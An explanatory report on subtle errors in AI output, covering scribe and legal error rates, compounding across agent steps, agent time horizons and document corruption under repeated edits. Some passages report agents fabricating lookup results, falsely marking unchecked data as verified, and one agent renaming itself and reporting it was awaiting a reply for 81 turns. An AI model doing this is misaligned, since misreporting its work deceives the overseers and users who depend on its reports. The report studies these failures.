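# Subtle Errors in AI-Assisted Expert Work: How They Compound and When Reliance Makes Outcomes Worse

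## What a subtle error is and how often AI makes one

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and produce text, code or other documents on request. An agent is an AI system, usually built around an LLM, that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on files or online services. Professionals now delegate much expert work to both. A clinician may use software that drafts a note from the audio of a consultation, a lawyer may ask an LLM for a research memo, and an accountant may have an agent sort invoices. A qualified person usually remains responsible for the result. Most of the output is right, but some of it contains errors that a competent reader has no particular reason to notice.

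A subtle error is a mistake in output that looks complete and plausible and triggers no warning. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries inside a hospital record system, gives an example. A patient had moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, but the AI summary listed it as "severe". The sentence still made medical sense, but the error could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment. Finding it requires someone to check the original notes, which the summary was supposed to save them from reading.

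A visible failure, by contrast, stops the work, as when a program crashes or a test fails. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note) in a Dutch-language clinic. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". Any doctor who reads the note will notice that mistake. The same scribe once put "Advice: continue chemotherapy" into a cardiology draft after the patient had talked about a history of cancer. That line is much closer to a subtle error, because it fits the patient and reads like something a doctor would write.

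Deliberate deception differs from an honest mistake because it would serve some aim. A deceptive model could place a falsehood where a reviewer was least likely to look. Researchers call one common type of honest mistake a hallucination, or sometimes a confabulation, meaning only that the output contains something the source material does not support. A firm that measures how many honest mistakes its reviewers catch this month can expect roughly the same next month, as long as the work and the model stay the same. It could not rely on that figure if a deceptive system adapted to the check.

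### From error to harm

Several things have to happen before a wrong word in a draft hurts anyone. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) collected errors from real clinic visits, including a note stating that a patient had diabetes when the patient did not. If the doctor missed that line during review and signed the note, another clinic might reuse it as medical history, and months later someone might choose a drug to suit a disease the patient never had.

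A person can catch a subtle error before it causes harm. In *Humans*, an Accounting Today article on AI mishaps, Gina Montgomery of the accounting firm Armanino describes a medical organisation that let an AI system order its supplies. The system misread a unit field and confused 20 boxes of gloves with 20 cases, but a person checking the order by hand caught the mistake.

Three quantities describe the early part of the sequence. The error rate is the share of outputs or steps that contain an error. The catch rate is the share of existing errors that a reviewer or check finds. The missed-error rate follows from them:

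missed-error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 2% of 1,000 documents are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those 20, they fix 12 and release 8, so the missed-error rate is 0.8% per document. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on the limits of human review, calculates this rate the same way and multiplies it by the volume of work. It adds that an institution observes only the errors it detects, so the firm in this example knows about the 12 errors its reviewers fixed but not the 8 it released.

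This makes the number of corrections a misleading measure of quality. If the catch rate drops from 60% to 30%, the firm finds 6 errors where it used to find 12, and it releases 14 where it used to release 8. A manager who tracks corrections would wrongly think quality had improved. The same thing happens if reviewers still catch 60% of the errors in the documents they read but read only half of them. Partial review is common. In a McKinsey survey that Accounting Today cites, only 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review all of its content before use.

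The formula simplifies by assuming that reviewers fix the errors they find without adding new ones, and that a document is either right or wrong.

### Units, severity and the standard of the count

A document can contain many errors, so an error percentage is nearly useless without a unit. For example, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report a 1.47% hallucination rate and a 3.45% omission rate. They recruited 50 doctors to check clinical notes based on transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. To find hallucinations, two clinicians read each note sentence by sentence and marked whatever the transcript did not support. To find omissions, they marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

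The doctors found that 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes were hallucinated (1.47%) and that 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts were omitted from the notes (3.45%). The two percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be added, and neither is the chance that a note contains an error. The 450 notes averaged 0.42 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted sentences each. At most 42% of the notes contained a hallucination, and the share was lower if some notes contained more than one.

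Asgari and colleagues got the 1.47% figure by pooling 18 experiments, so it also doesn't describe any one system. Most of the experiments tested a different prompt or workflow on 25 consultations. In one, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, which produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. One of the better runs produced 3. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. The model was always a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product.

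Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. They found that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that the study contains 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that worked only on hallucinations would therefore leave most of the major errors in place.

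Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to grade errors from 0 to 5 by their potential for harm. The examples show that the grade has little to do with how an error looks, since none of them would stand out in a well-formatted note. A level 2 error recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The false diabetes was a level 4. At level 5, a note omitted a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

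The measured error rate also depends on who counts the errors and how strictly. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model decided when the two disagreed. The panel upheld 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

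The researchers then repeated the review on a fifth of the notes, changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient. The share of candidates confirmed in that sample rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with a verified failure rose from 28% to 97%. Human reviewers gave the strict results some support. A physician author, working blind, upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The same physician author also judged nine important-looking candidates that the panel had rejected and considered all nine genuine failures, so the strict count probably leaves out real errors.

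Audits miss some errors, so the measured error rate depends on how the audit is done. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's preprint that found errors in 24.4% of AI notes with an automated reviewer and in 6.2% with unaided clinicians. Published rates also include glaring errors, which makes subtle errors look more common than they are, but auditors are most likely to miss the subtlest mistakes, which has the opposite effect. The published counts don't show which effect is larger.

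*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Rates differ widely even between studies that use the same source material. Asgari and colleagues, who took their consultations from a public collection called PriMock57, reported the 1.47% figure. Fox and colleagues used the whole collection and found a verified failure in 43.4% of the notes that their three scribes wrote from it. Different systems and standards explain part of the gap, but a large part of it arises because Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, while Fox and colleagues counted notes.

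### Rates in medicine, law and accounting

The best counts come from medicine. Taylor and colleagues studied notes from ordinary visits at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the evaluated notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and accidental inclusions in a further 9.3%, meaning that the scribe wrongly included something that came up in the visit or attributed it to the wrong person. In 5.3% of the notes they found an error with potential for serious harm if nobody corrected it. The physicians were volunteers judging drafts of their own visits, usually within hours and without a transcript. They had been in the room, which helped them judge the notes, but they could report only the errors they noticed.

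About 32% of those 356 notes raised some concern, nearly the same as the 31.3% that Fox and colleagues found in 2026 with a panel of AI models, other products and staged consultations. Some of that agreement must be luck, but the rates of omissions are also similar, with Fox and colleagues finding them in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% at Davis. A reasonable working estimate is that about a third of unreviewed AI scribe drafts contain an error worth correcting, and a much smaller share contain a dangerous one. Users' impressions are compatible with this, although they are based on memory rather than measurement. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 current users said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

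The errors that Fox and colleagues list are also good examples of subtle ones. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where the clinician could not have examined the patient. In one consultation, two of the scribes recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly taken it back.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* provides comparable evidence for law. In July 2025, it tested three specialist legal research products and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law, which law firms had supplied with reference answers. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing its source. They counted a response as accurate if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements. The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and the lawyers scored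 71%, the latter figure according to a press release from Alexi, one of the companies in the test.

The scoring gave partial credit, so 80% accuracy doesn't mean that 20% of answers were wrong. Some of the missing points belong to answers that were only incomplete. Partial credit also affects the comparison with the lawyers, who received fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost points by writing short answers that skipped elements of the reference answer. Questions involving more than one jurisdiction lowered average scores by 14 points. The companies could also withdraw their products before publication, which tends to make the tested products look better than the market they represent.

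Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported on an older test in which legal AI tools hallucinated on at least one query in six. It also reported that general-purpose chatbots had earlier hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. These figures count hallucinated responses, while the Vals figures are averaged marks, so together they can't show a trend. Still, ChatGPT matched specialist legal products on accuracy in 2025, which suggests that general chatbots have improved considerably since they invented material in most of their answers.

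The evidence from accounting is weaker. Accounting Today quotes practitioners but does not count errors per entry or per ledger. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, says that small hallucinations which a user pastes without reading make up 95% of the AI errors he has seen. That figure is a share of errors, not a measure of how often the output is wrong, and Wood adds that he has not seen many significant errors. Jeff Seibert, who runs the accounting software company Digits, warns that a chatbot asked to compare marketing spending across two years may return a figure that looks right but is slightly off. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells a product that keeps LLMs away from the arithmetic. According to these practitioners, a subtle error in accounts is typically an expense in the wrong category, an incorrect accrual, or a misread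 unit like the one in the glove order.

### How people do at the same work

These rates mean little without a comparison to the rate for people. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of about one error and four omissions in each human-written note, and they report that their best AI configurations did better. That claim should be discounted somewhat, because they picked the best of many configurations after repeated tuning on the same sort of consultation, then compared them with a count that other people had made by a different standard. In their own experiment, which judged clinicians' and AI notes by the same standard, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the AI's.

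Other comparisons favor humans. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. They fairly point out that flagging a fifth of physicians' notes may reflect the standard used as much as the notes themselves. They also cite a comparison of eleven AI scribe products with eighteen human note-takers, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

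Several teams have given reviewers a physician's and an AI's discharge summary of the same hospital stay without saying which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 such pairs at a Dutch academic hospital. Correctness scores were similar, and the AI summaries were more concise but less complete. However, average scores can hide a minority of summaries that a clinician would refuse to use. Both reviewers said they would trust the physician's version in routine care in 95.5% of cases, and the AI version in 85.3%.

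*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in New York. Residents with three minutes to improve each summary changed 31.5% of the AI versions and 44.8% of the physicians' versions. Senior doctors then rated the edited AI summaries as more complete, but also as containing more confabulations, or invented material.

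*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a San Francisco study, provides the most direct count. In it, 22 attending physicians reviewed a physician-written and an AI-written summary for each of 100 hospital stays. The AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' summaries 1.82. A typical error was equally harmful in both, at about 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 7, but the AI summaries had more errors, and their overall potential for harm was higher, at 0.84 against 0.36. Both of those scores are low, and only one of the 200 summaries, an AI one, reached the level of potential permanent harm. Nobody had corrected the AI drafts before the comparison. A reviewer would have to fix about 37% of the errors in the average AI draft, without adding any, to match the physicians' 1.82.

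## How small error rates compound over successive steps

The damage that errors do to a larger job depends as much on how its parts rely on each other as on the error rate for a single document or step.

Suppose an agent sorts invoices into expense categories and gets 99% of them right. If it sorts 1,000 unrelated invoices, it will get about 10 wrong on average. Those errors may be costly, but they do not affect the other 990 entries. In general, N separate pieces of work with an error rate of e will contain N × e errors on average, so doubling the amount of work only doubles the expected number of errors.

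Now suppose the agent reconciles an account in 100 steps, each building on the last, so that a single mistake makes the final balance wrong. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, all N steps are right with probability p^N. For 100 steps at 99%, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The agent is as accurate on each step as it was on each invoice, but nearly two in three reconciliations end in a wrong balance.

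METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, draws the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

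The formula p^N treats a wrong step as the end of the attempt. Real agents usually carry on, which allows contamination, where a wrong result they have stored can cause errors in every later step that uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, without ever checking whether Turner had received the question.

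Contamination can produce far more wrong results than N × e, because a step that makes no mistake of its own still gives a wrong answer if it starts from a wrong figure. The DELEGATE-52 benchmark tests for this kind of damage in documents that models edit repeatedly.

### How long a chain can get

To find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to some level s, set p^H = s and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore:

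H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use "horizon length" (H) for the number of steps at which the chance of completing the whole chain correctly falls to a chosen level. If that level is one half and each step is 99% accurate, H is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = −0.693 / −0.01005, or just under 69, so a chain of 69 steps is slightly more likely to fail than succeed. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the same is true of a chain of 693 steps. When the error rate e is small, ln(p) is close to −e, where p is the accuracy per step, so H is roughly 0.69 / e. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

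The table gives the longest chain that keeps the chance of success at or above each level.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 steps | 4 steps | none |
| 99% | 68 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

An even chance of success is a low standard for professional work. If the whole job must be right 99 times in 100, an agent that is 99.9% accurate at each step can take only 10 steps. A drop in accuracy to 99.8% halves that number, and a test of 500 steps could not reliably detect the drop, since the expected number of errors would rise only from 0.5 to 1.

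### Where the power law goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes every step has the same accuracy, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects itself. Neither assumption describes real agents well, and the true success rate can be much higher or lower than p^N.

The chance of an error-free run is higher than the formula predicts if errors cluster. For example, an agent might misread its instructions in 5% of runs, get a fifth of the steps wrong in those runs, and make no mistakes in the rest. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, but about 95% of its 100-step runs would be error-free, compared with 37% under the formula. METR found a similar pattern in practice. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results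 on the remainder. An average error rate hides this pattern, so using one in the formula is risky.

The number of steps isn't fixed either. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The time a person needs for a task also doesn't show how many steps an agent will take. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed as few as 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while coding tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25.

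This probably explains part of their main result. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. In coding, the average score for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

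Khanal and colleagues argue that success rates fall faster than the power law predicts as tasks get longer, but this was true for only some of the models they tested. If tasks of 30 to 120 minutes are treated as four times as long as the shortest ones, the power law predicts that Qwen3 30B would succeed on 33% of them, but it succeeded on 22%. For DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models in the study, the predicted rate is 74% and the actual rate was 85%. The factor of four is a rough guess, and each length category contains different tasks, so the study can't isolate the effect of length.

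In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) used synthetic tasks to control length more tightly. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of links and could discover each link only by inspecting the one before. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. The power law described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

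Even so, per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The power law can therefore fit the overall success rate even when its assumption of constant accuracy is false. Mittal tested older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the absolute numbers don't describe current agents.

### Errors that breed more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to find out why accuracy falls during a run. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

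One early mistake makes every later total wrong, so the researchers needed to separate old mistakes from new ones. They marked a turn as correct when the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell in later turns, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some of the damage. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Harder questions cannot explain this further drop, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

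Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text so far, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Making the models bigger didn't help. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) were almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history, but their accuracy still dropped when the history contained mistakes.

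The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the task right, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever came before. These models also discard their reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each turn more like a fresh start. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

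However, deleting history is not always a safe remedy. When Mittal shortened the record that agents carried forward, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Mittal attributes this to the agents losing useful intermediate work.

The finding about reasoning models is encouraging for current agents, which generally reason before they act, but it comes from one family of models on one artificial task. It also covers only new errors. If a running total is already wrong, it stays wrong even when the model adds the next number correctly.

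Evidence from more realistic work is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues cite a GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made later failures more likely, or some files may have been hard to edit, causing both the first failure and the later ones.

### What recovery is worth

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how contamination and recovery interact. At any step, a run is clean (it contains no error), contaminated (it contains an error but can still recover), or failed (it can no longer recover). At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r and fails with probability b.

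They set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 as illustrative values, not measurements. With no recovery, about 10% of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps. With r at 0.25, about 60% have. The table adds two values in between, calculated from the same model.

| Recovery rate per step (r) | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
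| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |

Clean runs pick up errors at the same rate in every row. The rows differ in how often a run fails once it contains an error. Without recovery, every contaminated run eventually fails. When r is 0.25, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail at each step, so one contamination in six ends in failure.

Under these assumptions, halving the error rate q without adding any recovery raises survival from 11% to 31%. With q unchanged, the ability to notice and undo mistakes at a recovery rate of just 0.05 has the same effect.

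The last column matters most for subtle errors. With no recovery, more than half of the runs still going after 100 steps are contaminated, compared with fewer than a tenth when r is 0.25. A supervisor who only checks that the agent is still working could not tell a contaminated run from a clean one. Recovery depends on detecting the error, so r is likely to be low for mistakes that set off no warning.

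### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Wang and colleagues also traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents divide up a task. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions using the web and other tools. They had an LLM, Anthropic's Claude, read the full record of each run and identify the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and what the agents did in response.

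In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the most common kind of error was a wrong decision made despite adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), such as reporting the result of a lookup the agent had never performed. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 88% of those runs.

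Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 34 runs, agents retried or changed their plans, but they never removed the error completely. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem recurred in another form.

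These percentages need some caution because Wang and colleagues did not have people repeat a sample of the annotations to see whether they agreed. As a partial check, they compared Claude's results with the decisive mistakes that people had already marked in the Who&When runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Claude was also looking for the earliest contributing fault, which favours the beginning of a run, and contrary evidence is easier to spot for a reader who knows that the run failed.

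A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only failures. It excludes runs in which an agent noticed the evidence, corrected the error and succeeded. The 88% figure therefore doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, and the study can't be used to get a realistic value for r. Many of the failed runs did, however, contain the information needed to correct them.

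### Whether the risk changes during a task

Researchers disagree about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Statisticians use the term "hazard" for the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. Researchers rely mainly on METR's data on whether agents succeed at software tasks and how long each task takes a skilled person.

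Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard fits the data reasonably well. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent would also succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the measured ratio was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

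In February 2026, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve. This curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. The finding that k was clearly below 1 for every model persuaded Ord.

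But a curve like this can be misleading, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one. Among tasks still running, the failure rate is 27.5% in the first hour but about 11% in the fourth, because by then most of the hard tasks have failed and most of those left are easy. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

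Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that even a perfectly measured curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Zhao therefore uses repeated runs of the same task to estimate how the hazard changes. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if every task has an even chance of success, but half of the time if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The rate of double success thus depends on how much the tasks differ, which lets Zhao estimate the change in hazard within them.

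Zhao found no statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. The evidence from the newer release is less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

Zhao's method also requires several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. One is that a long task behaves like a shorter task that continues. If longer tasks are also harder per minute for an agent, the results would look the same without errors building up. Running the same task at several lengths would separate these explanations.

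The experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Mittal come closer to that, because they observe individual steps. Both found that accuracy fell during a run, but mostly in older models or models that don't reason first. Whether it also falls in current agents remains an open question. There is no good evidence that an agent becomes safer as it proceeds, so a firm has little reason to relax its checks in the second half of a task because the first half went well.

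### How long a task agents can complete

The horizon formula also has an optimistic reading, which is the main argument of Sinha and colleagues. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a short test but allows a chain ten times as long. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of achievable tasks grows exponentially.

They measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go with at least 80% accuracy, and found 2,176 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Under the power law, these figures correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models would score almost 100% on a test of single additions. Wang and colleagues also cite a system that completed a million-step task by breaking it into small pieces and having copies of a model vote on each one.

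METR's measurements show a similar trend in more realistic work. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent would complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the second figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

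By May 2026, the strongest models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's updated evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Agents continued to improve on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but did worse where success required judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

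The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human completion time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

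The 50% standard is the larger problem for professional work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's summary that the best public models in early 2026 could complete tasks of about 12 hours at 50% success, but only about 1.5 hours at 80%. If the risk of failure were constant over time, the 80% figure would be near 4 hours. Reviewers also judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Unlike most expert work, METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and its researchers found that performance dropped substantially when they judged the work as a whole.

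METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Estimates therefore depend on the choice of curve. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 37 seconds. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull does, and that the data do not show which is right.

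## Damage to documents and accounts that AI edits repeatedly

Contamination is easier to measure in a file than in an agent's beliefs, because researchers can compare the file with the original. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research tested 19 models this way. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers document editing in 52 professional fields, including accounting, programming, crystallography and music notation.

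Laban and colleagues paired each edit with an instruction that reverses it. A perfect model would make the change, undo it and return the original document, so anything missing or altered at the end is damage. Because the original serves as the reference, an expert doesn't have to prepare a correct version for every edit, as scoring normally requires.

### Splitting and merging a ledger

In one example, the model starts with an accounting ledger, which is a list of dated transactions. Its first instruction is to split the ledger into files, one for each category of expense, so it has to decide where every transaction belongs and copy its details correctly. Its second instruction is to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A program written for ledgers then compares the result with the original entry by entry, ignoring harmless differences such as extra spaces, and gives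 a score from 0 to 100%.

If the model drops a transaction during the split, the merge can't restore it. If the model copies $1,540 as $1,450, the merged ledger will contain $1,450. The next pair of edits then starts from the damaged ledger. After ten pairs, or 20 interactions, the score measures how much of the original content is left.

Every interaction is a new session. Unlike the models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, the model has no access to its earlier conversation, so an old mistake can affect later work only through the files. This resembles an office where different people send the same document to an AI system on different days.

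The benchmark uses 310 real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens each (roughly 1,500 to 3,750 words). The researchers also gave the models irrelevant files on related topics, since a real working folder usually contains some.

### How much the models lost

The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost an average of about 25% of the content after 20 interactions. Gemini kept the most, at 80.9%. Danjou's *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation* reports an average loss of 50% across all 19 models.

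The damage varied greatly by field. Python programs lost less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026). Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. When GPT 5.2 made and reversed a single edit, it averaged 97.3% on science and engineering documents, 91.5% on structured records, and 89.9% on everyday documents such as recipes. Laban and colleagues link the pattern to training, because developers can automatically check a model's answers in fields like programming and reward the right ones.

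Edits that involved splitting, merging or classifying, all of which the ledger example requires, scored slightly lower than local changes to a few words. Average scores fell from 94.0% for edits that needed one type of operation to 82.6% for edits that combined five.

The researchers varied the conditions to see what made the damage worse. The table shows GPT 5.4's scores.

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
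|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Without irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools for reading files, writing files and running code | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Irrelevant files made almost no difference at the start but had lowered scores by about 6 points by the end. The gap in scores between small and large documents grew from 7 points to 31. A short trial would therefore miss most of the harm from irrelevant files or large documents. The size results come from a separate experiment with one model and five kinds of document, so they are less certain than the main result.

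None of the four OpenAI models tested with tools did better with them, and their final scores were about six points lower on average.

### What the average loss per edit hides

GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% of the content after 20 interactions. If it had lost the same fraction each time, it would have lost about 1.7% per interaction (the twentieth root of 0.715 is about 0.983), which may seem tolerable for a single edit.

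GPT 5.4's losses shrank from about 2.9% per interaction over the first two interactions to 0.4% per interaction over the last two. When the researchers ran it for 100 interactions, 58.7% of the document remained, whereas a constant loss of 1.7% per interaction would have left 19%.

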